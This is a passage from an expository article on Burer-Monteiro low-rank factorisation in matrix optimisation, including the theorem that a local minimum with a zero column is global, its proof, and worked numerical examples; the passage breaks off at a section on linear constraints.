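# Burer-Monteiro factorisation and the zero-column guarantee of global optimality

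## Matrix problems and their factored form

The Burer-Monteiro factorisation is a method for solving large optimisation problems in which the unknown is a matrix. Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro (2003) proposed it in *A nonlinear programming algorithm for solving semidefinite programs via low-rank factorization*. An ordinary solver stores and updates the full matrix $X$. Their method replaces $X$ with the product $RR^\top$ and stores only $R$, a thin matrix with as many rows as $X$ but only a few columns ($R^\top$ is the transpose of $R$, which exchanges its rows and columns). When $X$ is not symmetric, the method uses two thin factors, $U$ and $V$, and replaces $X$ with $UV^\top$.

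Working with the thin factors can cut memory use by a factor of a thousand or more, but it makes the problem nonconvex. A search on the original convex problem that can no longer improve has found a global minimum, whereas a search over the factors can in principle stall at a poor answer. In practice it seldom does, and much of the theory since 2003 is an attempt to explain why. One result that is unusually easy to use is that, for a wide class of these problems, a local minimum at which some column of the factors is entirely zero is a global minimum.

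### Rank, singular values, semidefinite matrices

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A matrix of rank 1 is a single column multiplied by a single row. A matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products and no fewer, so it equals $UV^\top$ for some $U$ and $V$ with $r$ columns each. An $m \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ can therefore be written down with $r(m+n)$ numbers, which is far fewer than its $mn$ entries when $r$ is small.

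Every matrix $X$ of rank $r$ has a singular value decomposition $X = P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ each have $r$ orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, called the singular values. The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries of $X$, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$. The nuclear norm $\|X\|_*$ is the sum $\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_r$. For example, the $2\times 2$ diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{10}$ and nuclear norm 4.

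The nuclear norm is used as a substitute for the rank, which takes only whole-number values and is impractical to minimise directly. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, describe the nuclear norm as the best convex approximation to the rank among matrices whose largest singular value is at most one. Adding the nuclear norm to an objective sets small singular values to exactly zero, much as a penalty on absolute values does to small coefficients in a regression.

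A symmetric matrix $X$ is positive semidefinite, written $X \succeq 0$, if $u^\top X u \ge 0$ for every vector $u$. Equivalently, all its eigenvalues are nonnegative. The singular values of such a matrix are its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

### Convexity and the kinds of minimum

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set.

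A global minimum has the lowest value anywhere, while a local minimum has the lowest value in some neighbourhood of itself. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also global. To see why, suppose $x$ is a local minimum and some other point $y$ has a lower value. The straight line between their points on the graph falls from $x$ to $y$, and the function lies on or below that line, so points arbitrarily close to $x$ have lower values than $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is a local minimum.

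A stationary point is one where the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero. Local minima of a smooth function are stationary, but without convexity there can also be saddle points, which are stationary but have a direction leading downhill. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, often distinguishes the two, because a negative eigenvalue means there is a direction of negative curvature, along which the function bends downwards. A second-order stationary point has zero gradient and no direction of negative curvature. Every local minimum of a smooth function is a second-order stationary point, but the reverse can fail. For example, zero is a second-order stationary point of $x^3$ but not a local minimum. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious, and the factored method can fail by converging to one.

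### Two model problems

The first model problem is the semidefinite program, for which Burer and Monteiro designed their method:

$$\min_X\ \langle C, X\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle A_i, X\rangle = b_i \ \ (i = 1,\dots,k), \qquad X \succeq 0.$$

Here $X$ is a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix, the symmetric matrices $C$ and $A_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are given, and $\langle A, B\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products of $A$ and $B$. The objective and the $k$ constraints are linear, so the only difficult condition is $X \succeq 0$.

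A standard example is the Max-Cut problem, which asks for a division of the $n$ nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. If each node has a label $x_i = \pm 1$, the matrix $X = xx^\top$ is positive semidefinite, has ones on its diagonal and has rank 1, and the number of edges cut is a linear function of $X$. Max-Cut is NP-hard, but dropping the rank constraint gives a semidefinite program with $k = n$ constraints, one for each diagonal entry. As Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2016) recount in *The non-convex Burer–Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs*, Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 how to round the solution of this program to a cut within a factor of 0.878 of the best.

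The second model problem has no constraints and a penalty instead:

$$\min_X\ G(X) = \ell(X) + \lambda \|X\|_*,$$

where $X$ is any $m \times n$ matrix, $\ell$ is a smooth convex loss that measures the misfit to some data, and the weight $\lambda > 0$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls towards low rank. In matrix completion the data are a few known entries of a large table, and $\ell$ is half the sum of squared errors on those entries. Waldspurger (2021), in *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery*, gives the usual illustration: rows are viewers, columns are films, the known entries are ratings, and the low rank expresses the similarity of viewers to each other and of films to each other.

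### What the full matrix costs

Both problems are convex, which makes them easy in theory. Desef (2025), in *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information*, notes that standard algorithms solve semidefinite programs to any chosen precision in polynomial time and memory, but that their poor scaling with the side of the matrix is a serious obstacle in practice. According to Boumal and colleagues, interior-point methods, the usual high-accuracy solvers, run out of memory once $n$ passes a few thousand.

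Storing the unknown matrix also limits the size of the problem. A symmetric matrix with 100,000 rows has about 5 billion distinct entries, which take 40 GB in double precision (8 bytes each). A factor $R$ with 100,000 rows and 50 columns has 5 million entries and takes 40 MB. The gap can be wider for rectangular problems. Ouyang, Pong and Yue (2025), in *Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization*, mention recommendation problems with millions of rows and columns. A million-by-million matrix would take 8 TB, while two factors with 50 columns each take 800 MB. Many convex algorithms for the penalised problem are also slow, because they compute a singular value decomposition at every step, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the dimensions.

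The factored form helps only because the solver does not have to multiply the factors out. The entry of $RR^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $R$, so a solver can compute $\langle C, RR^\top\rangle$ by visiting only the nonzero entries of $C$, using $r$ multiplications for each inner product. For a sparse graph with 20,000 nodes and 40,000 edges, the solver computes 40,000 inner products instead of forming a matrix with 200 million distinct entries.

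### The symmetric substitution

Putting $X = RR^\top$ into the semidefinite program, with $R$ of size $n \times r$, gives

$$\min_{R}\ \langle C, RR^\top\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle A_i, RR^\top\rangle = b_i \ \ (i = 1,\dots,k).$$

The factored problem drops the constraint $X \succeq 0$ because $RR^\top$ always satisfies it, since $u^\top RR^\top u = \|R^\top u\|^2 \ge 0$ for every $u$. Conversely, every positive semidefinite $X$ of rank at most $r$ can be written as $RR^\top$. The columns of $R$ are orthonormal eigenvectors of $X$ with nonzero eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, with zero columns added if the rank is less than $r$. The factored problem therefore ranges over exactly the feasible $X$ of rank at most $r$.

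Let $r^*$ be the lowest rank of any solution to the convex problem. If $r \ge r^*$, the factored problem can represent a solution of that rank and has the same minimum value as the convex problem. If $r < r^*$, it cannot represent any solution. The upper bound on $r^*$ depends on the number of constraints $k$ and is small for many problems.

Linear functions of $X$ become quadratic in $R$. In the Max-Cut program, for example, the constraint that $X$ has ones on its diagonal becomes the constraint that each row of $R$ has length one, so the unknown is a collection of $n$ points on the unit sphere in $r$ dimensions. The sphere is not convex, since the segment between two of its points passes through the inside.

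The factor is also not unique. If $W$ is an $r \times r$ orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, with $WW^\top = I$), then $RW$ gives the same product as $R$. Burer and Monteiro (2005) prove in *Local Minima and Convergence in Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* that any two factors of the same size with the same product differ only by such a $W$. Solutions with two or more columns therefore come in continuous families. These families are harmless in themselves because all their members represent the same $X$.

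### The rectangular substitution and the nuclear norm

The penalised problem needs one more idea. Replacing $X$ by $UV^\top$ in $\lambda\|X\|_*$ alone would leave a term that still calls for the singular values of the product. An identity removes it:

$$\|X\|_* = \min_{UV^\top = X}\ \tfrac12\left(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\right),$$

where $U$ and $V$ may have any fixed number of columns that is at least the rank of $X$.

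For single numbers, if $uv = 4$, then $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ is 8.5 at $u = 4$, $v = 1$ and reaches its minimum, 4, at $u = v = 2$. The general proof has two parts.

For the first half, take the singular value decomposition $X = P\Sigma Q^\top$ and set $U = P\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $V = Q\Sigma^{1/2}$. Then $UV^\top = X$. Since the columns of $P$ have length one, the squared length of the $i$-th column of $U$ is $\sigma_i$, so $\|U\|_F^2 = \sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_r = \|X\|_*$. The same holds for $V$, so $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\right) = \|X\|_*$. Any extra columns are zero and add nothing.

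The second half shows that no other factorisation does better. Suppose $UV^\top = X$. Because $P$ and $Q$ have orthonormal columns, $P^\top X Q = \Sigma$, and so

$$\|X\|_* = \operatorname{tr}(P^\top U V^\top Q) = \langle U^\top P,\ V^\top Q\rangle \le \|U^\top P\|_F\, \|V^\top Q\|_F \le \|U\|_F\,\|V\|_F \le \tfrac12\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. The second holds because multiplying by a matrix with orthonormal columns cannot increase the Frobenius norm, and the third holds because $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$.

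If $(U, V)$ is the balanced split, then $(UW, VW)$ also attains the minimum for every orthogonal $W$. Lee, Liang and colleagues (2022) state the identity in *Accelerating Nuclear-norm Regularized Low-rank Matrix Optimization Through Burer-Monteiro Decomposition*, but list only the balanced split and its column reorderings as minimising pairs.

The factored problem is now

$$\min_{U,V}\ F(U,V) = \ell(UV^\top) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\right),$$

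with $r$ columns in each factor. Its minimum equals that of the convex problem once $r \ge r^*$. To see this, note first that the identity gives $G(UV^\top) \le F(U,V)$ for every pair, so $F$ can never go below the minimum of $G$. Next take a solution $X^*$ of the convex problem with rank $r^*$, split it evenly, and pad the factors with $r - r^*$ zero columns. At that pair $F$ equals $G(X^*)$, the minimum of $G$. The two minima therefore agree. It also follows that any global minimiser $(U,V)$ of $F$ yields a solution $UV^\top$ of the convex problem, because $G(UV^\top)$ is at most $F(U,V)$, which is already as low as $G$ can go.

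The substitution also removes the kinks of the nuclear norm, which occur wherever a singular value reaches zero, just as $|x|$ has a kink at $x = 0$. Low-rank solutions lie exactly at these kinks. The sum of squares is smooth, so $F$ is as smooth as $\ell$ and plain gradient methods apply.

The two substitutions are closely related. If $R$ is $U$ stacked on top of $V$, then $RR^\top$ is a positive semidefinite matrix of side $m+n$ with $UV^\top$ as its upper right block, and its trace is $\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2$. Recht and colleagues use this construction to express the nuclear norm of $X$ as half the smallest trace of a positive semidefinite matrix that has $X$ in that block. In *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, Haeffele and Vidal (2017) replace the Euclidean lengths of the columns with a more general penalty on each pair of columns, which can for instance force the factors to be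 non-negative, and still obtain a convex function of $X$.

### What factoring loses

The smallest case already shows the damage. Let $X$ be a single number $x$, let $\ell(x) = \tfrac12(x-2)^2$ and let $\lambda = 1$. The convex problem is to minimise $\tfrac12(x-2)^2 + |x|$, and its only minimum is at $x = 1$, with value 1.5. With $x = uv$ it becomes

$$f(u,v) = \tfrac12(uv-2)^2 + \tfrac12(u^2+v^2).$$

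This function has global minima at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, both with value 1.5, in agreement with the theory. The origin is their midpoint, and $f = 2$ there. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so $f$ is not convex.

The gradient at the origin is zero. Along the line $u = v = t$ the function is $\tfrac12 t^4 - t^2 + 2$, which at first decreases from 2 as $t$ moves away from 0. Along $u = -v = t$ it is $\tfrac12 t^4 + 3t^2 + 2$, which increases. The origin is therefore a saddle point. The factoring created it, since the convex objective decreases from $x = 0$ towards $x = 1$. Gradient descent that starts at the origin never moves, and with small steps it converges to the origin from any point on the line $u = -v$. From almost anywhere else it reaches one of the two minima. These three are the only stationary points, so $f$ has no spurious local minimum. In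 larger problems, too, $(0,0)$ is a stationary point of $F$ whatever the loss.

Burer and Monteiro raised this difficulty in their 2003 paper, asking whether anyone can expect to find a global solution of a non-convex problem in practice, and answered with experiments. On the Max-Cut program for a graph with 20,000 nodes and 40,000 edges, the factored method finished in 501 seconds. The spectral bundle method, one of the strongest rivals for large problems at the time, took 245,993 seconds, or more than 68 hours. The speed-up was not universal, and on some graphs with special structure the spectral bundle method finished almost at once.

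The spectral bundle method works on the dual problem, whose values bound the true minimum from below, while the factored method approaches it from above. On that largest graph the two final values differed by less than 0.01 per cent. A search stuck at a bad local minimum would have left a visible gap, and none appeared across the Max-Cut tests. Even so, Burer and Monteiro called their confidence "largely experimental" and had no formal proof of convergence. In 2005 they still described an optimum that was "always achieved experimentally", and set out to explain why.

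The 2005 paper shows that $R$ is a local minimum of the factored problem exactly when $RR^\top$ is a local minimum of the semidefinite program with the extra constraint that the rank is at most $r$. The change of variables therefore adds no local minima of its own, but the rank constraint is not convex and can create spurious ones. Boumal and colleagues point out that some readers took the result to mean that the factored problem has no spurious local minima.

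An example by Li, Zhu and Tang (2016), in *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, has such a trap, and it is small enough to check by hand. The task is to recover the $2 \times 2$ matrix of ones by minimising a weighted squared error over positive semidefinite $X$, with no penalty and a single column $R = (x,y)^\top$. If the squared weights are 5 on the diagonal and 1 off it, the objective is

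$$\tfrac52(x^2-1)^2 + \tfrac52(y^2-1)^2 + (xy-1)^2.$$

The convex problem has one solution, with value 0, and the factored problem attains it at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The factored problem also has a local minimum near $(0.82, -0.82)$ with value $10/3$. Li and colleagues show that such points appear once the largest squared weight exceeds three times the smallest.

The bad point is a local minimum when there is only one column, but not once a zero column is added. Changing that zero column to $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)^\top$ while keeping the first column fixed makes the objective $\tfrac{10}{3} - \tfrac{20}{3}\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^4$, which is lower than $10/3$ for every small $\varepsilon \neq 0$.

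## Why a local minimum with a zero column is global

The spurious local minimum in the example by Li and colleagues was no longer a minimum once the factor gained a zero column, because small entries in that column lowered the objective. Haeffele and Vidal prove in their 2017 paper that, for a wide class of factored problems, any local minimum with a zero column is a global minimum. A zero column makes it possible to add a small amount of any rank-one matrix to the product. When the loss is convex and differentiable, if none of these additions lowers the objective, no other change does either.

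### The theorem and the penalties it covers

Write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th columns of $U$ and $V$. The factored problem is

$$\min_{U,V}\ f(U,V) = \ell(UV^\top) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^r \theta(u_i, v_i),$$

where $\lambda > 0$ and the penalty $\theta$ assigns a cost to each pair of columns. The theorem needs the following:

- The loss $\ell$ is convex and differentiable as a function of the full matrix $X = UV^\top$.
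- The penalty scales with degree 2, meaning that $\theta(\alpha u, \alpha v) = \alpha^2\theta(u,v)$ for every $\alpha \ge 0$. It is zero at $(0,0)$ and never negative.
- The penalty grows without bound whenever the entries of $uv^\top$ do.

The penalty may take the value $+\infty$, which forbids a pair of columns outright. It does not have to be convex.

Under these hypotheses, suppose $(\tilde U, \tilde V)$ is a local minimum of $f$ and, for some $i$, the columns $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ are both zero. Then $(\tilde U, \tilde V)$ is a global minimum of $f$. The product $\tilde U\tilde V^\top$ is also a global minimum of the convex problem

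$$\min_X\ \ell(X) + \lambda\,\Omega(X),$$

where $\Omega(X)$ is the lowest total penalty $\sum_i \theta(u_i,v_i)$ over all ways of writing $X$ as $UV^\top$, with any number of columns.

The function $\Omega$ is convex because it is subadditive and positively homogeneous. Putting the columns of a factorisation of $X$ next to those of a factorisation of $Z$ gives a factorisation of $X+Z$, so $\Omega(X+Z) \le \Omega(X)+\Omega(Z)$. Scaling both factors by $\sqrt\alpha$ multiplies the product and the penalty by $\alpha$, so $\Omega(\alpha X) = \alpha\,\Omega(X)$.

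The growth condition keeps $\Omega$ from collapsing to zero. If $\theta(u,v) = \|u\|^2$ and $v$ need only have non-negative entries, then halving $u$ and doubling $v$ leaves $uv^\top$ unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this drives the penalty to zero for any product.

The table lists some of the penalties that Haeffele and Vidal's framework covers. Here $\|v\|$ is the Euclidean length of $v$, $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the weights $\gamma$ are positive.

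| Kind of factor | Penalty $\theta(u,v)$ |
|---|---|
| Low rank only (nuclear norm) | $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ |
| Non-negative factors | $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$, and $+\infty$ if $u$ or $v$ has a negative entry |
| Sparse $V$ | $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2+\gamma\|v\|_1^2)$ |
| Sparse $U$ and $V$ | $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\gamma_u\|u\|_1^2+\|v\|^2+\gamma_v\|v\|_1^2)$ |
| Symmetric, $X = RR^\top$ | $\|u\|^2$, and $+\infty$ unless $u = v$ |

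The sparse penalties use $\|v\|_1^2$. The more familiar penalty $\|v\|_1$ has degree 1, so the theorem does not cover it unless it multiplies a norm of $u$, as in $\|u\|\,\|v\|_1$. In the usual non-negative matrix factorisation, the user fixes the number of columns and adds no penalty, whereas in the non-negative case here the penalty limits how many columns are in use.

The theorem also allows an extra variable $Q$ that the method does not factor. In robust principal component analysis, for instance, $Q$ holds a few large errors in the data and the loss is $\tfrac12\|Y - X - Q\|_F^2 + \gamma\|Q\|_1$, where $\|Q\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The loss must then be convex in $X$ and $Q$ together, but it need only be differentiable in $X$.

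### The proof

Let $\tilde X = \tilde U\tilde V^\top$, and let $G = \nabla\ell(\tilde X)$ be the gradient of the loss, a matrix of the same size as $X$. The proof compares the local minimum with two kinds of nearby points and then uses convexity.

**Filling the zero column.** Take any vectors $u$ and $v$, and replace the zero pair with $(\sqrt\varepsilon\,u, \sqrt\varepsilon\,v)$ for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. The product becomes $\tilde X + \varepsilon uv^\top$, and the total penalty rises by $\varepsilon\,\theta(u,v)$ because $\theta$ has degree 2. The value of $f$ cannot fall near a local minimum, so

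$$\ell(\tilde X + \varepsilon uv^\top) - \ell(\tilde X) + \varepsilon\lambda\,\theta(u,v) \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the filling inequality:

$$\langle G, uv^\top\rangle + \lambda\,\theta(u,v) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } u \text{ and } v.$$

In words, no new pair of columns reduces the loss faster than it adds to the penalty.

**Rescaling the columns.** Multiply both factors by $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}$, and separately by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The product becomes $(1\pm\varepsilon)\tilde X$ and the total penalty $P = \sum_i\theta(\tilde u_i,\tilde v_i)$ becomes $(1\pm\varepsilon)P$. Neither change can lower $f$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and taking the limit gives $\langle G,\tilde X\rangle + \lambda P \ge 0$ for the plus sign and $-\langle G,\tilde X\rangle - \lambda P \ge 0$ for the minus sign. Together they give the scaling equality:

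$$\langle G,\tilde X\rangle + \lambda P = 0.$$

This equality holds at every local minimum, with or without a zero column.

**Using convexity.** Let $(U,V)$ be any other pair of factors, with any number of columns. A convex function lies above its tangents, so $\ell(UV^\top) \ge \ell(\tilde X) + \langle G, UV^\top - \tilde X\rangle$. Since $UV^\top$ is the sum of the rank-one matrices $u_iv_i^\top$,

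$$f(U,V) \ \ge\ \ell(\tilde X) - \langle G,\tilde X\rangle + \sum_i\big[\langle G,u_iv_i^\top\rangle + \lambda\,\theta(u_i,v_i)\big].$$

Every bracket is non-negative by the filling inequality, and $-\langle G,\tilde X\rangle = \lambda P$ by the scaling equality. Hence $f(U,V) \ge \ell(\tilde X) + \lambda P = f(\tilde U,\tilde V)$, which proves the theorem.

Because $(U,V)$ may have any number of columns, adding columns to $(\tilde U,\tilde V)$ cannot help either. The argument also solves the convex problem. Put $W = -G/\lambda$. Adding up the filling inequality over the columns of a factorisation of $Z$ gives $\langle W,Z\rangle \le \Omega(Z)$ for every matrix $Z$, and the scaling equality gives $\langle W,\tilde X\rangle = P \ge \Omega(\tilde X)$. So $\langle W, \tilde X\rangle = \Omega(\tilde X) = P$, and for every $Z$

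$$\Omega(Z) \ge \Omega(\tilde X) + \langle W, Z - \tilde X\rangle.$$

A matrix $W$ with this property is a subgradient of $\Omega$ at $\tilde X$, which replaces the gradient where $\Omega$ is not differentiable. $\tilde X$ is optimal for the convex problem exactly when $G + \lambda W = 0$ for some subgradient $W$. Haeffele and Vidal build their own proof around this condition.

Small changes to a nonzero pair $(\tilde u_i,\tilde v_i)$ alter the product, to first order, only by matrices of the form $\tilde u_i q^\top + p\,\tilde v_i^\top$. When the factors are thin, most matrices are not sums of such terms, so even at a local minimum the loss may decrease in a direction that these changes cannot produce. With a zero column, small changes to the factors can move the product in any rank-one direction. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the directional derivative of a differentiable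 loss is linear in the direction, so checking the rank-one directions checks all of them. A point without a zero column needs a separate test, described in "Checking a candidate and adding a column".

### Why the penalty must have degree 2

The square roots in the proof work because the penalty, like the product, is quadratic in the factors. With a penalty of lower degree the theorem is false. For example, adding the degree-1 penalty $\tfrac14(|u|+|v|)$ to the scalar loss $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2$ gives an objective whose value at the origin is 2. With $s = |u|+|v|$, the product $uv$ is at most $s^2/4$, so the objective is at least $2 + \tfrac14 s - \tfrac12 s^2$, which is above 2 for $0 < s < \tfrac12$. The origin is therefore a strict local minimum, and its only column is zero. It is not a global minimum, because the objective is about 0.71 at $u = v = \sqrt2$.

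A penalty of higher degree can be reduced by using more columns, so it never favours a small number of them. Suppose the penalty on each column pair is $u^4+v^4$. One pair with $u = v = \sqrt x$ represents the positive number $x$ with a penalty of $2x^2$. Splitting $x$ equally among $r$ pairs reduces the total penalty to $2x^2/r$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows.

Haeffele and Vidal (2015) describe both failures in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* and give the general rule that the penalty and the map from factors to output should scale with the same degree. Their theorem covers any sum of column-wise terms that satisfies this rule, with $\varepsilon^{1/p}$ in place of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the common degree is $p$. Ordinary weight decay violates the rule for products of three or more factors (see "Networks with three or more layers"). The proof uses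 convexity of the loss only in the tangent inequality, but the theorem fails without convexity, which matters for "Fine-tuning large models with low-rank updates".

### A worked example

Let $Y$ be the $3\times3$ diagonal matrix with entries 5, 3 and 1, written $\operatorname{diag}(5,3,1)$. Take $\lambda = 2$ and $r = 3$, so that the factored problem is

$$\min_{U,V}\ F(U,V) = \tfrac12\|UV^\top - Y\|_F^2 + \|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2.$$

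The convex problem is to minimise $\tfrac12\|X-Y\|_F^2 + 2\|X\|_*$. The solution is $X = \operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$, obtained by lowering each singular value of $Y$ by $\lambda = 2$ and stopping at zero. The error term is $\tfrac12(4+4+1) = 4.5$ and the penalty is $2\cdot 4 = 8$, for a total of 12.5.

The balanced factors are $U = V = \operatorname{diag}(\sqrt3,1,0)$, whose third columns are zero. The gradient of the loss at $X = UV^\top$ is $G = X - Y = \operatorname{diag}(-2,-2,-1)$. For the nuclear norm penalty with $\lambda = 2$, the filling inequality is $-u^\top G v \le \|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$. It holds because the largest singular value of $G$ is 2, so $-u^\top G v \le 2\|u\|\|v\| \le \|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$. The scaling equality also holds, since $\langle G,X\rangle = -6-2 = -8$ and the penalty is 8.

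Now take $U = V = 0$. All three columns are zero, the gradient of $F$ is zero, and the value is $\tfrac12(25+9+1) = 17.5$. This is far from optimal, and the theorem does not apply because the point is a saddle point. Putting $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the top left corner of both factors changes the value to

$$\tfrac12(\varepsilon-5)^2 + 5 + 2\varepsilon = 17.5 - 3\varepsilon + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2,$$

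which is lower for small $\varepsilon$. The words "local minimum" in the theorem therefore cannot become "stationary point".

The example has other stationary points of this kind. Setting the gradient of $F$ to zero gives $(Y-X)V = 2U$ and $(Y-X)^\top U = 2V$, so the product $X$ must keep a subset of the singular values of $Y$ that exceed 2, each lowered by 2, and drop the rest. Four products are possible. In each case, at most two of the factors' three columns are linearly independent, so the factors have a zero column, possibly after a rotation. The last column of the table gives the change in $F$, to first order in $\varepsilon$, when the zero column is replaced by $\sqrt\varepsilon\,u$ in $U$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon\,v$ in $V$, with the best choice of unit vectors $u$ and $v$.

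| Product $UV^\top$ | Value of $F$ | Largest singular value of $Y - UV^\top$ | Change from filling a zero column |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 17.5 | 5 | $-3\varepsilon$ |
| $\operatorname{diag}(0,1,0)$ | 17 | 5 | $-3\varepsilon$ |
| $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$ | 13 | 3 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| $\operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$ | 12.5 | 2 | none |

Among stationary points with a zero column, only a global minimum cannot be improved by filling that column. An algorithm that stops at any stationary point could return 13 and report a zero column, so it matters whether the algorithm reaches a local minimum. The section "Getting an algorithm to a local minimum" covers this.

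The converse of the theorem is false. With $r = 2$ columns, the point $U = V$ with columns $(\sqrt3,0,0)^\top$ and $(0,1,0)^\top$ is still a global minimum, but neither column is zero.

### Symmetric factors and rank deficiency

The guarantee holds under weaker conditions when the factorisation is symmetric and the objective is smooth. Let $g$ be a convex, twice differentiable function of a symmetric matrix, and minimise $g(RR^\top)$ over matrices $R$ with $r$ columns. If $R$ is a second-order stationary point and its columns are linearly dependent, then $RR^\top$ minimises $g$ over all positive semidefinite matrices. $R$ need not have a zero column or be a local minimum.

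The proof is similar. Let $X = RR^\top$ and $S = \nabla g(X)$. The gradient of $g(RR^\top)$ with respect to $R$ is $2SR$, so $SR = 0$ at a stationary point and therefore $\langle S,X\rangle = 0$. This equation replaces the scaling equality.

Since the columns of $R$ are dependent, there is a unit vector $z$ with $Rz = 0$. For any vector $v$, move from $R$ to $R + t\,vz^\top$. The terms linear in $t$ drop out of the product because $v z^\top R^\top = v(Rz)^\top = 0$, which leaves

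$$(R+t\,vz^\top)(R+t\,vz^\top)^\top = X + t^2\,vv^\top.$$

The objective along this line is $g(X) + t^2\,v^\top S v$ plus terms of higher order than $t^2$. No direction has negative curvature, so $v^\top S v \ge 0$ for every $v$, which means that $S$ is positive semidefinite. Now take any positive semidefinite $Z$. By convexity,

$$g(Z) \ge g(X) + \langle S,Z\rangle - \langle S,X\rangle = g(X) + \langle S,Z\rangle \ge g(X),$$

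because the inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative.

If the columns of $R$ are linearly dependent, a rotation can turn one of them into zero. Let $z$ be a unit vector with $Rz = 0$, and let $W$ be an orthogonal matrix whose last column is $z$. Then $RW$ has last column $Rz = 0$, and $(RW)(RW)^\top = RR^\top$. Since the objective depends on $R$ only through $RR^\top$, $RW$ is a local minimum or second-order stationary point whenever $R$ is. A guarantee for factors with a zero column therefore also holds for factors with linearly dependent columns.

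The rectangular problem with the nuclear norm has the same symmetry. Stacking $U$ on $V$ gives a symmetric factor $R$, and $F$ is a smooth convex function of $RR^\top$, equal to the loss of its upper right block plus $\tfrac\lambda2$ times its trace. So a second-order stationary point is again globally optimal if $Uz = 0$ and $Vz = 0$ for some nonzero $z$. At a stationary point it is enough to check one factor. Setting the gradient of $F$ to zero gives $GV = -\lambda U$ and $G^\top U = -\lambda V$. Multiplying the first equation by $U^\top$ and the second by $V^\top$ shows that $U^\top U = V^\top V$, so $\|Uz\| = \|Vz\|$ for every $z$.

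This matters when reading a solver's output. Rotating the second and third columns of $U = V = \operatorname{diag}(\sqrt3,1,0)$ by 45 degrees gives the columns

$$(\sqrt3,0,0)^\top,\quad (0,\tfrac1{\sqrt2},0)^\top,\quad (0,-\tfrac1{\sqrt2},0)^\top.$$

After a rotation, the factors may have no zero column, but the point is just as optimal. Since every rotated version has the same value, a solver will usually stop at one without a zero column. It is therefore better to compute the rank of the factors than to look for a column of zeros.

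With other penalties, dependent columns prove nothing. Rotating a non-negative factor usually produces negative entries, and rotating a sparse factor usually fills it in. Take the same $Y$ and $\lambda$, require all entries of $U$ and $V$ to be non-negative, and use $r = 2$. Let both columns of $U$ and both columns of $V$ equal $(\sqrt{1.5},0,0)^\top$. The product is $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$ and the value is 13, while $\operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$ has non-negative factors and the value 12.5. The point is nevertheless a local minimum. To see why, put small entries $p_1,p_2 \ge 0$ into the second row of $U$ and $q_1,q_2 \ge 0$ into the second row of $V$. To second order, the value changes by

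$$\tfrac34(p_1+p_2)^2 + \tfrac34(q_1+q_2)^2 + \sum_i (p_i^2+q_i^2) - 3\sum_i p_iq_i.$$

For non-negative entries this is at least $\sum_i\left[\tfrac74(p_i^2+q_i^2) - 3p_iq_i\right]$, which is positive unless all the entries are zero. Entries in the third row raise the value by even more, and changes to the first row cannot lower it. If negative entries were allowed, $p_1 = q_1 = t$ and $p_2 = q_2 = -t$ would change the value by $-2t^2$, so the point would be a saddle.

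One can move from this local minimum to a point whose second column is zero without changing the value, by shrinking the second column pair and growing the first so that the product stays at $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$. Setting this column to $(0,\sqrt\varepsilon,0)^\top$ in both factors then lowers the value by about $\varepsilon$, so the point is a saddle point. A rotation that leaves the objective unchanged can never take a local minimum to a saddle point. For non-negative or sparse factors, the zero column must therefore be present in the local minimum itself.

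### Linear constraints

The semidefinite program is harder to handle because filling a zero column usually breaks its constraints. In the Max-Cut program, each row of $R$ must have length one, so putting a nonzero entry in the last column requires shortening the rest of the row by an amount that can be computed exactly.

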